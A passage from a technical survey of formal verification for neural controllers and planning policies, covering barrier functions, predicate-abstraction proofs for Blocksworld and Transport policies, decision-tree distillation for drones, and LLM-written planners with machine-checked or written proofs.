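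None of six general-purpose solvers could settle the same query. The closed-loop verifier NNV took 711 seconds to prove the original network safe for 0.1 seconds of driving from 0.009% of the states, and three similar tools proved nothing. These were 2022 tools, and they also had to analyse the motion, which N3V did not. The cruise control is unrealistic because braking is set to 100, about ten times gravity if the units are metres and seconds. The printed invariant also has a small flaw at its edge. A car that starts exactly at its stopping distance comes to rest at distance 0, but safety requires more than 0. Making the invariant's inequality strict would fix this.

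The second study is the VerticalCAS analysis from the previous section. Proving two networks safe for intruders in level flight took about 20 minutes each, and listing all the failures of each unsafe network took 3.7 to 5.5 hours. A partial check of climbing and descending intruders also found failures in the two networks proved safe for level flight.

In the third, a network steered an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew 30,000 steps without a crash. N3V still found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The failures require particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occurred in the simulator because it drew each gust at random.

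### A highway car that never crashed in simulation

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the same approach to a car on a single lane whose neighbours may brake or accelerate at any time. If both cars brake, the controlled car must stop behind the point where the car in front stops. The invariant assumes the weakest guaranteed braking for the controlled car and the hardest possible braking for the other. For example, a controlled car that drives at 30 metres per second and can always brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop. If the car in front drives at 20 metres per second and brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared, it can stop in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 65 metres. The proof allows the controller's reaction time and braking to vary within their limits during the trip.

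The first network, with two layers of 256 neurons, had no crashes in 1,000 simulations. The verifier took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network breaks the rule. Breaking the rule does not always cause a crash, since the car in front may not brake, but simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes. The original simulations missed the problem because the other cars rarely or never braked. Prebet and colleagues changed this and repeated the test with two kinds of run-time protection. A monitor replaces a forbidden action with a fallback, while a shield takes the network's most probable permitted action. The table gives the share of runs with a crash, followed by the average reward, a measure of driving performance.

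| Other cars | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely brake | 0%, 17.63 | 0%, 16.72 | 0%, 17.63 |
| Often brake | 99.6%, 5.44 | 0%, 16.47 | 0%, 16.47 |

They also trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where the car in front often made emergency stops. It did not crash in simulation either, but the verifier found 11,059 regions with forbidden actions, and thousands of runs from these regions ended in crashes. In 221 of these runs, the car would have crashed even if it had braked, which the proof rules out.

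The cause was the simulator, which moves cars in discrete time steps. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second should stop after 10 metres. If each step uses the speed from the start of the step, the car travels 10.5 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds and 10.05 metres with steps of 0.01 seconds. Prebet and colleagues had also found that the simulator's "faster" action could make the car brake, and had corrected this before training their networks. They concluded that the original simulator is not a reliable basis for training a safe car.

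### Barrier functions as filters

A barrier function describes an invariant with a single number h, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. The robot's margin m is an example. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, give the standard definition of a control barrier function. First, h must be negative in every unsafe state. Second, in every state where h is at least 0, some available command must satisfy

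(rate of change of h) + α · h ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant or, more generally, an increasing function of h. The value of h may therefore fall, but ever more slowly as it nears 0, and at 0 it may not fall at all.

The robot's margin changes at a rate of −v · (1 + u/5), where u is the commanded acceleration. The condition becomes

u ≤ 5 · (α · m/v − 1).

A filter passes the network's command through if it is within this limit and otherwise lowers it to the limit. Full braking, u = −5, is always within the limit, so the filter always has an allowed command. The constant α determines how early the filter intervenes. At 10 metres per second and α = 1, the robot may accelerate at u = 2 only if it is at least 24 metres from the wall. With α = 10, it needs only 11.4 metres.

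The condition has to hold at every instant, though, and a real filter runs at intervals. Suppose α is 10, the robot is 11.4 metres from the wall, and the filter runs every 0.1 seconds. The filter permits an acceleration of 2 m/s², and by the next check the margin has fallen from 1.4 metres to −0.014 metres. The robot is then 1.4 centimetres too close to the wall to stop, even with full braking. The earlier figure of 11.414 metres includes these 1.4 centimetres because its derivation accounted for the control period.

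A control barrier function shows that a safe command exists in every state of the set, but not that the network will output it. A network that runs without a filter needs a further proof that its commands satisfy the barrier inequality.

Lyapunov functions can similarly prove progress toward a goal. A Lyapunov function is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the system can take. Under standard conditions, this means the system converges to the goal. The states where the function is below a fixed value also form an invariant, so one function can prove both safety and progress if that set contains no unsafe states.

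### Barriers that are networks themselves

The robot's margin came from a formula for stopping distance, but more complicated systems often have no such formula. Conventional search methods generally require the equations of motion and the barrier to be polynomials. Many researchers therefore train a network to be the barrier or Lyapunov function, usually in a loop:

1. Sample states and train the network with a loss that penalises every violation of the conditions.
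2. Have a verifier search the whole state space for a violation.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and return to step 1. If it proves that none exists, the function is valid.

Some work stops after the first step and reports a low loss, but a function proves safety only if it has also passed the second step. If the conditions fail in 0.01% of the state space and training samples 10,000 states at random, there is about a 37% chance that no sample falls in the faulty part, and the loss can then be zero. A system that reaches one of the missed states may leave the set, after which the function no longer guarantees safety.

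That step is difficult because the conditions involve both the network's value and its slope multiplied by the equations of motion. Vertovec and colleagues computed linear bounds on all of these and split any region where the bounds were too loose. They proved six barrier networks valid using a modest graphics card. For two of them, each with two layers of 64 neurons, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while the general solver dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds, and dReal ran out of time on it. Another network with two layers of 64 neurons needed 36 minutes and three million regions, so here too size does not reliably predict difficulty. These proofs cover only the barrier, so a system that relies on it still needs a filter or a verified policy.

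The annual verification competition includes a benchmark of learned safety certificates called cersyve, which covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each file combines the certificate, the policy and the equations of motion into a single network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the property must hold over the entire bounded state space. Each task has one certificate that was only pre-trained and one that was fine-tuned. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 instances and refuted the other six, so half of these certificates were invalid. They do not report which ones failed. NeuralSAT proved four instances and PyRAT two. CORA proved six but also gave one wrong answer.

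The competition's drone controller comes with a learned Lyapunov function. Each of the benchmark's 80 properties covers only a ring of states in which the function lies between two values, so proving one property does not establish stability over the whole region. The designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. Applying the proofs to the original equations would require a bound on the approximation error.

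*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate verification step. Its loss uses sound bounds over whole sets of states instead of sampled points, so if training converges, the barrier is valid by construction. Training took only a few passes on most of the paper's benchmarks, while FOSSIL, an established tool, often needed many rounds of training and verification, each with up to 1,000 passes.

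### Several robots at once

Barriers that are each valid alone may conflict when combined. The highway study treats a car ahead and a car behind as separate cases. The controlled car must brake if the car ahead is too close and speed up if the car behind is too close. A car between two others may have no action that satisfies both rules, so a proof for each pair of cars does not cover all three.

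Recent work on multi-robot teams instead trains one barrier network that takes a graph of a robot's surroundings as input. In *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the graph contains targets, obstacles and the robots within communication range, and the network is designed to use the symmetries of the robots' motion. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) addresses teams whose robots have different capabilities. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) is about certificates that cover both reaching a goal and avoiding danger.

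Verifying such a function for a whole team is much harder than anything in the competition. Ten robots with four state variables each have 40 variables in total, compared with at most six in the cersyve benchmark, and halving each variable's range once would create about a trillion regions. Anyone assessing a multi-robot safety claim should therefore ask whether a verifier checked the conditions for every possible arrangement of neighbours, and up to how many neighbours. Simulations without collisions can't establish this, as the highway car showed.

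*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) moves verification to run time. A run-time check can focus on states near the current one, which is a much smaller task. But it may reveal a fault in the barrier only when the robot is already close to the fault, so the robot still needs a fallback that does not depend on the barrier.

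## Proving a neural policy safe in a discrete planning problem

The invariants described so far came from a formula or from training. If a planning problem has finitely many states and exact rules, as in stacking blocks or loading a truck, a program can construct the invariant. Listing every state is feasible only for small problems, since ten variables with ten values each give 10 billion states. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced policy predicate abstraction, which works with groups of states instead.

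### Grouping states by simple constraints

In these problems, a state assigns each variable an integer within fixed limits. Each action has a condition for when it can be taken and a linear rule for how it changes the variables. The policy is a ReLU network that scores each action, and the system takes the highest-scoring one. Proving the policy safe means showing that no run from a permitted start state reaches an unsafe state, however long the run is.

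A predicate is a constraint, such as "y ≥ 3" or "x ≤ y", that is true or false in each state. Two states belong to the same group if every predicate has the same truth value in both. The tool draws an arrow from group A to group B if, in at least one state in A, the network chooses a possible action that leads to a state in B. It then follows the arrows from every group that contains a start state.

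If no reachable group contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe. Every real step has a matching arrow between groups, so a real run cannot leave the reachable ones. Together these groups form an invariant, so the proof covers runs of any length. Ordinary predicate abstraction, an established technique for checking systems without neural networks, draws an arrow for every possible action, whether or not the network would choose it.

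### A truck and a weak bridge

Suppose a truck's position x is 0 at the depot, 1 in a yard and 2 on a bridge, and its load y is between 0 and 5 packages. "Drive" takes it to the next position. "Unload" removes one package and is possible only in the yard. The run ends on the bridge, which can carry two packages, so a state is unsafe if x = 2 and y ≥ 3. The truck starts at the depot with at most four packages. Its policy is a small network:

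score of "drive" = ReLU(y − 3.5) + ReLU(3.5 − y) + 1

score of "unload" = 2x

At the depot, "unload" scores 0, so the network always drives. In the yard, it chooses as follows.

| Load in the yard | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of "drive" | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Score of "unload" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Choice | Drive | Drive | Drive | Unload | Unload | Drive |

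The network makes a mistake when the truck has five packages, but this never happens because the truck starts with at most four and no action adds any. The policy is therefore safe, and the tool has to prove it.

Suppose that earlier rounds have produced the predicates x ≥ 1, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 3. They divide the states into six groups: depot, yard and bridge, each with a light load (up to two packages) or a heavy one (three or more). An arrow leads from the heavy depot group to the heavy yard group. Another leads from there to the heavy bridge group, because the network drives when it has five packages. The tool has found a path to an unsafe group, and it checks whether the danger is real:

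1. It ignores the network and looks for a real run with the same actions. One exists: the truck starts with four packages and drives twice. If there were no such run, the grouping alone would have caused the alarm, and the tool would add predicates by standard methods.
2. It runs the network on each state of this run. In the yard with four packages, the network chooses "unload", not "drive", so this run cannot happen. The alarm is false for this run, and the cause is the network's choice.
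3. It compares this state with the witness, the state that justified the arrow. The witness is the yard with five packages. The two states differ only in y, so the tool adds the predicate y < 5. If they differed in several variables, it would add one predicate for each.
4. It rebuilds the groups. Loads of three and four are now separate from a load of five. In the yard with three or four packages, the network only unloads, and no arrow leads to the groups with five. The truck can reach the bridge only with a light load, which completes the proof.

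The third step, witness splitting, also works out what the new predicate requires at each earlier point on the path. Driving does not change the load, so the predicate stays the same in this example.

The new predicate will not usually fall so exactly at the point where the network's choice changes. If the truck could hold nine packages and the witness had eight, the tool would add y < 8. Loads of five to seven would then stay in the same group as four, and the next round would produce another false alarm. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), proved that the rounds always end, because each one separates at least two states that shared a group and the number of states is finite. The method is therefore a complete verifier, although in the worst case it ends up with one state per group.

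The result also depends on the start condition. If the truck could start with five packages, the same network would be unsafe, but detecting this would require running the tool again.

### One copy of the network per query

To decide whether to draw an arrow between two groups, the tool uses a solver to check a single decision. The query therefore contains one copy of the network, along with the constraints for the two groups and the rule for the action. Bounded model checking, a common alternative, checks a whole run at once and needs a copy of the network for every step. With two layers of 64 neurons, a 20-step run involves 2,560 ReLUs instead of 128, and each extra ReLU can double the number of cases. A 20-step check also doesn't cover longer runs.

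Checking an alarm doesn't require more copies of the network either, because the first step leaves the network out and the second only runs it on known states. But the tool tests only one real run for each alarm, so it may miss a genuine failure in another run with the same actions. If it does, the path to the unsafe group remains in later rounds until the tool finds that failure. The completeness proof accounts for this.

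The tool saves more time by first letting the variables take fractional values, so it can use Marabou, a solver built for neural networks. If Marabou finds no fractional state that justifies an arrow, the tool can rule out whole-number states too.

With few predicates, the groups are large and the network can behave in many ways within each one, so the queries are slow. Many predicates mean many queries, because k predicates can produce up to 2^k groups. The 2022 version of the method used predicates chosen by hand and was fastest with a moderate number. Witness splitting, added in 2023, automated the choice of predicates.

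### The 2023 experiments

Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on 27 combinations of problem and network. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and each run was limited to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. In Blocksworld, a policy stacks blocks and must not leave too many on the table. In the sliding-tile puzzle, certain tile positions are unsafe. In Transport, a truck must deliver packages across a bridge with limited capacity. Moving a block or tile can fail, and the proofs cover every combination of successes and failures.

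The method proved 14 of the policies safe, showed that 6 were unsafe and left 7 undecided. The table gives the Blocksworld results. "Cost-aware" networks also receive as input the current cost of moving each block, which rises when a move fails.

| Blocks | Type of network | 16 neurons per layer | 32 per layer | 64 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cost-ignoring | Safe, 9 s | Safe, 13 s | Safe, 82 s |
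| 6 | Cost-ignoring | Safe, 4 min | Safe, 5 min | Safe, 99 min |
| 8 | Cost-ignoring | Safe, 8.1 h | Undecided | Undecided |
| 4 | Cost-aware | Safe, 6 min | Safe, 10 min | Safe, 7.0 h |
| 6 | Cost-aware | Safe, 40 min | Safe, 22 min | Undecided |
| 8 | Cost-aware | Unsafe, 3 min | Undecided | Undecided |

For the smallest networks that ignore costs, going from four blocks to six made the proof about 30 times slower, and going from six to eight slowed it by a further factor of more than 100. Widening the layers from 16 to 64 neurons multiplied the time by about 10 with four blocks and 23 with six. Most runs that finished needed fewer than 80 predicates. Eight blocks is a small planning problem, and these networks are tiny compared with the learned planners in earlier sections.

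The tool settled seven more cases when it first explored the groups that agree with the unsafe condition on the most predicates.

Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, a general model checker, and tried several of its algorithms. None proved any policy safe. But in three of the six unsafe cases, the best algorithm found the failure 10 to 22 times faster than policy predicate abstraction. Policy predicate abstraction was faster in the other three, all from Transport. So it makes sense to search for failures with bounded model checking before attempting a proof.

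### Policies that are safe because they stall

The networks in the 2023 experiments could choose actions that were impossible in the current state. Such a choice ended the run, and a run that ends before reaching an unsafe state counts as safe. For example, a truck policy that tried to unload at the depot, where unloading is impossible, would never leave the depot and would count as safe.

*Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) extends the method to policies that choose only among possible actions (applicability filtering). This makes the queries harder. For the policy to choose "drive", every other action must either score lower or be impossible, and the solver has to consider both options for each one. A direct encoding settled only seven of the 27 cases.

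The two most helpful changes were writing a separate short either-or condition for each rule of an action, instead of spelling out every combination, and dropping conditions that the group's constraints already decide. With all the improvements, the tool settled 18 cases, eight as safe and ten as unsafe. The time for one four-block network fell from 11.5 hours to 40 seconds. Filtering can still add a lot of time, though. One six-block proof took 98 seconds without it and 6.3 hours with it.

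Filtering also changed some of the verdicts. Two sliding-tile policies that the 2023 paper proved safe are unsafe when they have to choose a possible move. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues also report in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024) that neither the sliding-tile policies nor the original Transport policies ever reach their goal. The 12 remaining safety proofs from 2023 all concern Blocksworld.

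The 2024 method also ends a run when it reaches the goal, so a failure after that point does not count. Vinzent and Hoffmann call this a "reach-avoid" property, but a policy can satisfy it without ever reaching the goal, as long as it avoids unsafe states. They leave proofs of progress to future work.

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues also applied the method to neural policies with continuous inputs, for a small robot with laser distance sensors. They asked whether the robot ever drives into an obstacle that starts K steps away. For one safe network, the proof time stayed about the same as K grew, because the tool kept finding the same simple reason for safety. Their model over-approximates how the sensor readings change, so reported failures may be false alarms.

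### Actions with known probabilities of failure

If a block slips once in a hundred moves, a proof that covers every outcome may be impossible, but the risk may still be acceptable. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to compute bounds on the probability that a policy ever reaches an unsafe state. The bounds cover the worst start state and, where the problem leaves something open without giving a probability, the worst outcome. Unlike an estimate from sampled runs, they are certain if the probabilities in the model are correct.

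The transitions between groups now have probabilities. Because the groups over-approximate the real system, the highest probability of reaching an unsafe group is an upper bound on the real probability of reaching an unsafe state. To get a lower bound, the tool collects paths to unsafe groups, starting with the most probable, and checks that real runs of the policy can follow them.

This creates a new kind of false alarm. Suppose two paths each lead to an unsafe group with probability 0.2. Both are real, but the truck must start with three packages for one and four for the other. The abstraction adds the two probabilities to get 0.4, although no single start state has a risk above 0.2. The tool fixes this by adding a predicate that separates the two start states, such as y ≤ 3. It keeps refining the abstraction until the two bounds are at most 5 percentage points apart.

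Vinzent and colleagues modified their earlier problems so that random events could directly cause failures, for instance by making blocks drop onto the table. The table of selected results covers cost-ignoring Blocksworld networks and one Transport network, all without applicability filtering.

| Problem | Neurons per layer | Bounds on the risk | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 37–41% | 18 s |
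| 4 blocks | 32 | 25–27% | 33 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 17–19% | 2.1 h |
| 6 blocks | 16 | 95–100% | 79 s |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 27–30% | 4.0 h |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 95–100% | 8.7 h |
| Transport | 16 | 10–100% | Not finished |

The tool finished 16 of 32 cases within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. In ten of the 16, the risk was at least 95%. In five unfinished cases, the bounds on the risk were less than 30 percentage points apart, but in ten others they only placed it between 10% and 100%. Filtering again made the task harder, as most cases with it did not finish and most without it did. One reason is that the tool may have to collect more than 10,000 improbable paths before their total probability exceeds the limit it is checking.

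No policy had a worst-case risk below 10%. Poor training may not be the reason, because the results do not show how low the risk could be under the best possible policy. Checking only whether the risk is below a fixed limit is often faster than the full analysis. For one cost-aware four-block network, confirming that the risk was at most 50% took 399 seconds, while the full analysis took 1,145 seconds.

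Of five general probabilistic model checkers, only Storm finished any case, and it took 180 seconds on a problem that the new method solved in less than 80.

### What a proof for four robots says about five

Each of these proofs applies to only one problem size. A network built for four blocks has a fixed number of inputs and cannot run on a problem with five. Graph networks can handle any number of objects or robots because they treat each one as a node, use the same weights at every node and combine messages from neighbouring nodes. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues said that supporting such networks was a major step still to be taken.

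Even if a verifier could handle a graph network, a proof for one team size might not hold for a larger one. Suppose a robot's score for "wait" is 2.5 when another robot is in the cell ahead, and its score for "go" is the number of robots behind it. In a team of four with one robot ahead, at most two can be behind, so "go" scores at most 2 and the robot waits. A verifier could prove that the robot always waits in this situation for teams of up to four. With a fifth robot, "go" can score 3, and the robot drives into the one ahead.

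A proof can cover every team size if each decision depends on a limited neighbourhood. Suppose each robot considers at most 12 others within a fixed range, and two robots can collide in the next step only if they are within that range. A verifier could then check that two nearby robots never make conflicting moves under any arrangement of neighbours. This query needs a copy of the network for each of the two robots and inputs for all their neighbours.

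Such a proof covers only collisions, not deadlocks, which can involve a chain of robots much longer than any neighbourhood. The CS-PIBT shield already prevents vertex and swapping conflicts for any number of robots and any network, so a designer who can use it does not need this query.

### Proofs for every problem size

Researchers in generalized planning look for a single policy or program that solves every instance of a domain, such as Blocksworld with any number of blocks. *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision* (2021) describes how to prove by hand that a learned policy does this. In domains without dead ends, the proof must show that the policy allows at least one action in every non-goal state and that every action it allows reduces some measure of the remaining work. Because the measure always falls, no state can repeat. Each instance has finitely many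 states, so every run ends, and it can end only at a goal.

Clearing a block in Blocksworld is a simple example. If the robot's hand is empty, the policy picks up the top block of the pile above the target. If the hand is full, it puts the block on the table. Let n be the number of blocks above the target, and let h be 1 if the hand is full and 0 if it is empty. The measure 2n + h falls by 1 with every action because picking up a block lowers n by 1 and raises h by 1, and putting it down lowers h by 1. One of the two actions is always possible while blocks remain above the target. The argument does not depend on the total number of blocks, so it holds for any number. A Lyapunov function proves progress in continuous systems in much the same way.

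Such proofs are practical because the policies are short rules about features people can understand, such as the number of blocks above a target. A network with thousands of weights has no obvious measure of how much work remains.

Without a proof, one can only test a policy on larger instances, where it may fail. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) trained policies on small instances of 12 domains in which actions can have several outcomes. The policies generalised in seven domains, and the paper proves some of these policies correct. In the other five, they failed on larger instances. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) tested policies on instances much larger than those in training and found only a few flaws, which the small instances had not revealed.

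Automatic proofs that cover every problem size used to be limited to very simple cases. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most recent earlier method had succeeded on tasks such as clearing one block or delivering goods with a single vehicle. In the paper's approach, a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, writes both a planning program and a proof in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The theorem states that for every start and goal that satisfy the domain's constraints, each action in the program's plan is possible when its turn comes, and the last state satisfies the goal. The approach produced a program with a valid proof for 12 of 13 standard domains.

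The proof covers only instances that meet those constraints, which people have to supply. In one domain, a man walks along a one-way path to a gate, where he must tighten some nuts, and each spanner he finds on the way works only once. The general solution is to pick up every spanner and use a different one for each nut. If the constraints allowed more nuts than spanners, some instances would have no solution, so no proof could exist. The verified planner is an ordinary program that the language model writes in advance. The model makes no decisions when the program runs, so the proof does not need to cover a neural network.

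## Decision trees, generated code and explanations as routes to a proof

Engineers who already have a trained network can sometimes avoid verifying it by building a simpler model that makes nearly the same choices. This technique, called distillation, usually produces a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in an action.

### Fitting a tree to a network

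Each question in a decision tree compares one quantity with a fixed number, such as "is the front reading below 1 metre?". The inputs that lead to the same end point, or leaf, form a box, and the action is the same throughout it. A verifier can therefore follow each box of states through the equations of motion with a single known action and has no ReLUs to split.

A tree that learns only from the network's own runs will sooner or later make a mistake and reach a state for which it has no data. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this in a loop called VIPER:

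1. Run the network and record its choice in each state.
2. Fit a tree to these choices.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these choices to the data and return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

VIPER gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would lose a lot of reward, because a policy that usually agrees with the original can still perform badly. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy disagrees with the original about once per run and loses the entire reward, while another disagrees far more often and loses almost none.

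Their trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and performed as well as the networks on three simple control tasks. In a toy version of the video game Pong, the verifier found a path on which the tree would miss the ball. After lengthening the paddle slightly, they could prove that the tree never loses.

### Drones that send each other messages

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applies distillation to teams of up to seven simulated drones. The drones have 200 steps to capture three targets on a 20 by 20 grid, and their networks choose both the moves and the messages they exchange. For each drone, Farooq and Iqbal fitted a tree with about 1,800 questions to 100,000 recorded choices. With five drones, trees that used only the drones' raw observations agreed with the networks on 78.2% of the choices held back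 for testing. Adding hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised agreement to 97.9%.

They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a model checker that computes the probability of an event over all runs of a finite model. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The table compares some of PRISM's results with 10,000 simulated runs of the original networks.

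| Event | Requirement | Trees, PRISM | Networks, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone violates the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| The drones always keep their distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures all three targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The networks did slightly better in every row. According to the paper, the safety differences are within the 95% confidence intervals, but each is larger than the margin of error printed beside it. The trees and the networks therefore behave differently, although here the trees' results understate the networks' performance.

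PRISM's figures are partly estimates. A joint model of all the drones would be too large, so Farooq and Iqbal analysed each pair separately and added up the collision probabilities. The sum is a valid upper bound if the probability for each pair is right, but those probabilities depend on how the other drones behave, which Farooq and Iqbal estimated from 1,000 recorded runs. For seven drones, the total is 0.41%. The paper allows for an error of 0.08 percentage points in each of the 21 pairs. Errors of that size would raise the total by 1.68 points to 2.09%, although the paper states that it would still be well below the 1% limit.

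### Why 99% agreement proves nothing about the network

Suppose a robot has 10,000 possible states, and in 100 of them an obstacle is directly ahead. The tree brakes in all 100, while the network drives on. They make the same choice in the other 9,900, so they agree in 99% of states. A proof that the tree never hits an obstacle is correct, but it doesn't apply to the network, which hits every obstacle it meets.

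Even random disagreements between the network and the tree add up over a run. If they agree with 99% probability at each step, the chance that they agree throughout 200 steps is about 13%. After a disagreement, the network may enter states that the tree never reaches.

Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound for this. If the tree and the network disagree in a fraction ε of choices and a run has H steps, then

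risk with the network ≤ risk with the tree + H · ε.

For the drones, the bound is 0.003 + 200 · 0.021, or about 4.2. Since a probability can never exceed 1, this is uninformative, as the paper acknowledges. To show that the networks' collision risk is at most 1%, ε would have to be at most 0.007/200 = 0.000035, meaning agreement on at least 99.9965% of choices. At that rate, the paper's test set of 20,000 choices would contain fewer than one disagreement on average, too few to confirm the rate.

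The problem disappears if the tree controls the robot. The verifier then analyses the policy that runs, and disagreements with the network affect only how well the robot performs. Bastani and colleagues meant their trees to be used this way. Deploying the trees in the drone study would remove the largest gap in the argument, but the argument would still depend on estimates of how the other drones behave.

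A designer can also skip the network and train a tree directly by trial and error. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) starts with such a tree and repairs it. When the verifier finds a box of states that breaks the requirement, the method traces the box back to earlier states and trains the tree further from those states. In one task, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In 53 of 60 attempts, the method turned a failing tree into one that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position.

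The method was less successful on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where it raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of 200. High rewards did not make the trees easy to certify. No tree with a near-maximal reward was proved safe for all 200 steps, and one was proved safe for only 27. Because the method over-approximates, some of these trees may be safe for longer than was proved.

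A tree that a verifier can handle may still be unreadable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot work through the deep trees VIPER produces. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors look only at the parts of a tree that lead to likely collisions. These parts have 8 to 15 nodes.

### Planners that language models write as code

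A planner for many robots can, like the planners of Stein and colleagues, be an ordinary program that a language model writes in advance. In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent repeatedly changes a planner's source code, tests it in simulation and looks for the cause of any delays. People set the goals and occasionally steer the search.

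The first test was a 2024 competition in which robots on a grid with 819 free cells receive new tasks as they finish old ones. With 800 robots, the generated planner completed an average of 4,253 tasks, 35% more than the better of the top two entries. With 100 to 700 robots, the gain was 7% to 11%. The search took 42 hours and cost about $700.

The second test simulated real warehouses, where robots have a physical shape and their moves take different lengths of time. With 65 robots, the generated planner, CGAR, completed 775 orders per hour, compared with 488 for the warehouse company's tuned planner. CGAR also did better in five other warehouses, but the company had not tuned its planner for those. This search took 178 hours and cost about $4,800.

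Eder and colleagues also prove that CGAR never causes a collision and that it completes every goal in finite time unless the dispatcher withdraws or replaces it. The proof rests on a set of parking positions, connected by fixed paths, where robots can stand without touching each other. There must be at least one more position than there are robots. CGAR follows two rules:

- It starts a motion only if the space the robot will sweep through is clear of all other robots and their current paths, and if a plan will still exist for bringing every robot back to a parking position.
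- If the oldest goal is still unfinished after a set time, it pauses normal traffic and brings all the robots back. It then moves the robot with that goal, shifting others into vacant positions as in a sliding puzzle.

The first rule prevents collisions however long each motion takes. The second ensures progress, because new goals always rank behind older ones. With n robots, at most n − 1 goals can be ahead of any goal, and each ends in finite time.

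The theorem sets no deadline, and it assumes that every motion finishes, so it does not cover a robot that breaks down in an aisle. It also assumes that a robot can reach every goal from some parking position without disturbing the others. This is false for 16 storage locations in one warehouse and five in another, for which the paper outlines a workaround. Finally, the proof assumes that the code for the safety checks is correct. It is a written argument about the algorithm, whereas the proofs by Stein and colleagues are machine-checked and cover the program itself.

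As with the readable policies for Blocksworld, the proof can refer to things the program explicitly tracks, here the age of a goal and the current recovery plan. But most of CGAR's code consists of heuristics that only propose motions, and the proof does not depend on them. The same theorem would hold if a neural network proposed the motions, so CGAR's safety layer is in effect a shield that also guarantees progress.

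A planner written in code can also be hard to check. Eder and colleagues report that the agent's programs accumulated so many interlocking special cases that developers find them hard to audit or change. Reconciling the guarantee with performance also took work. CGAR's first version enforced the guarantee so rigidly that the robots moved almost one at a time and completed hardly any orders.

### Saliency maps

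Other techniques leave the network in place and try to explain its choices. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. One common way to make such a map is to blur one small patch at a time and measure how much the output changes.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested a popular interpretation of saliency maps. In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Maps of a trained network often highlight a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggests that the network has learned to aim at gaps. But when the researchers mirrored the wall, moving the gap to the other side, the highlighted area did not move with it. They also found 46 claims in earlier papers that relied on saliency maps to describe what a network was doing. Only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence.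 *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps as mainly an exploratory tool in this field.

### Inputs that provably fix a decision

A formal explanation, also known as an abductive explanation, comes with a proof. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) gives a definition with two conditions. Suppose a network f makes the decision f(x) = y. A set H of inputs explains this decision if:

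1. f(x′) = y for every x′ that has the same values as x on the inputs in H, whatever its other values are.
2. No smaller set contained in H meets the first condition.

Suppose a robot has three sensors (front, left and right) that each output 1 if something is near and 0 if not. Its network computes the score 2 · front + left + right, and the robot brakes if the score is above 1.5. All three sensors now output 1, so the score is 4 and the robot brakes.

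| Inputs held at 1 | Lowest possible score | Always brakes? | Formal explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | No |
| Left | 1 | No | No |
| Right | 1 | No | No |
| Front | 2 | Yes | Yes |
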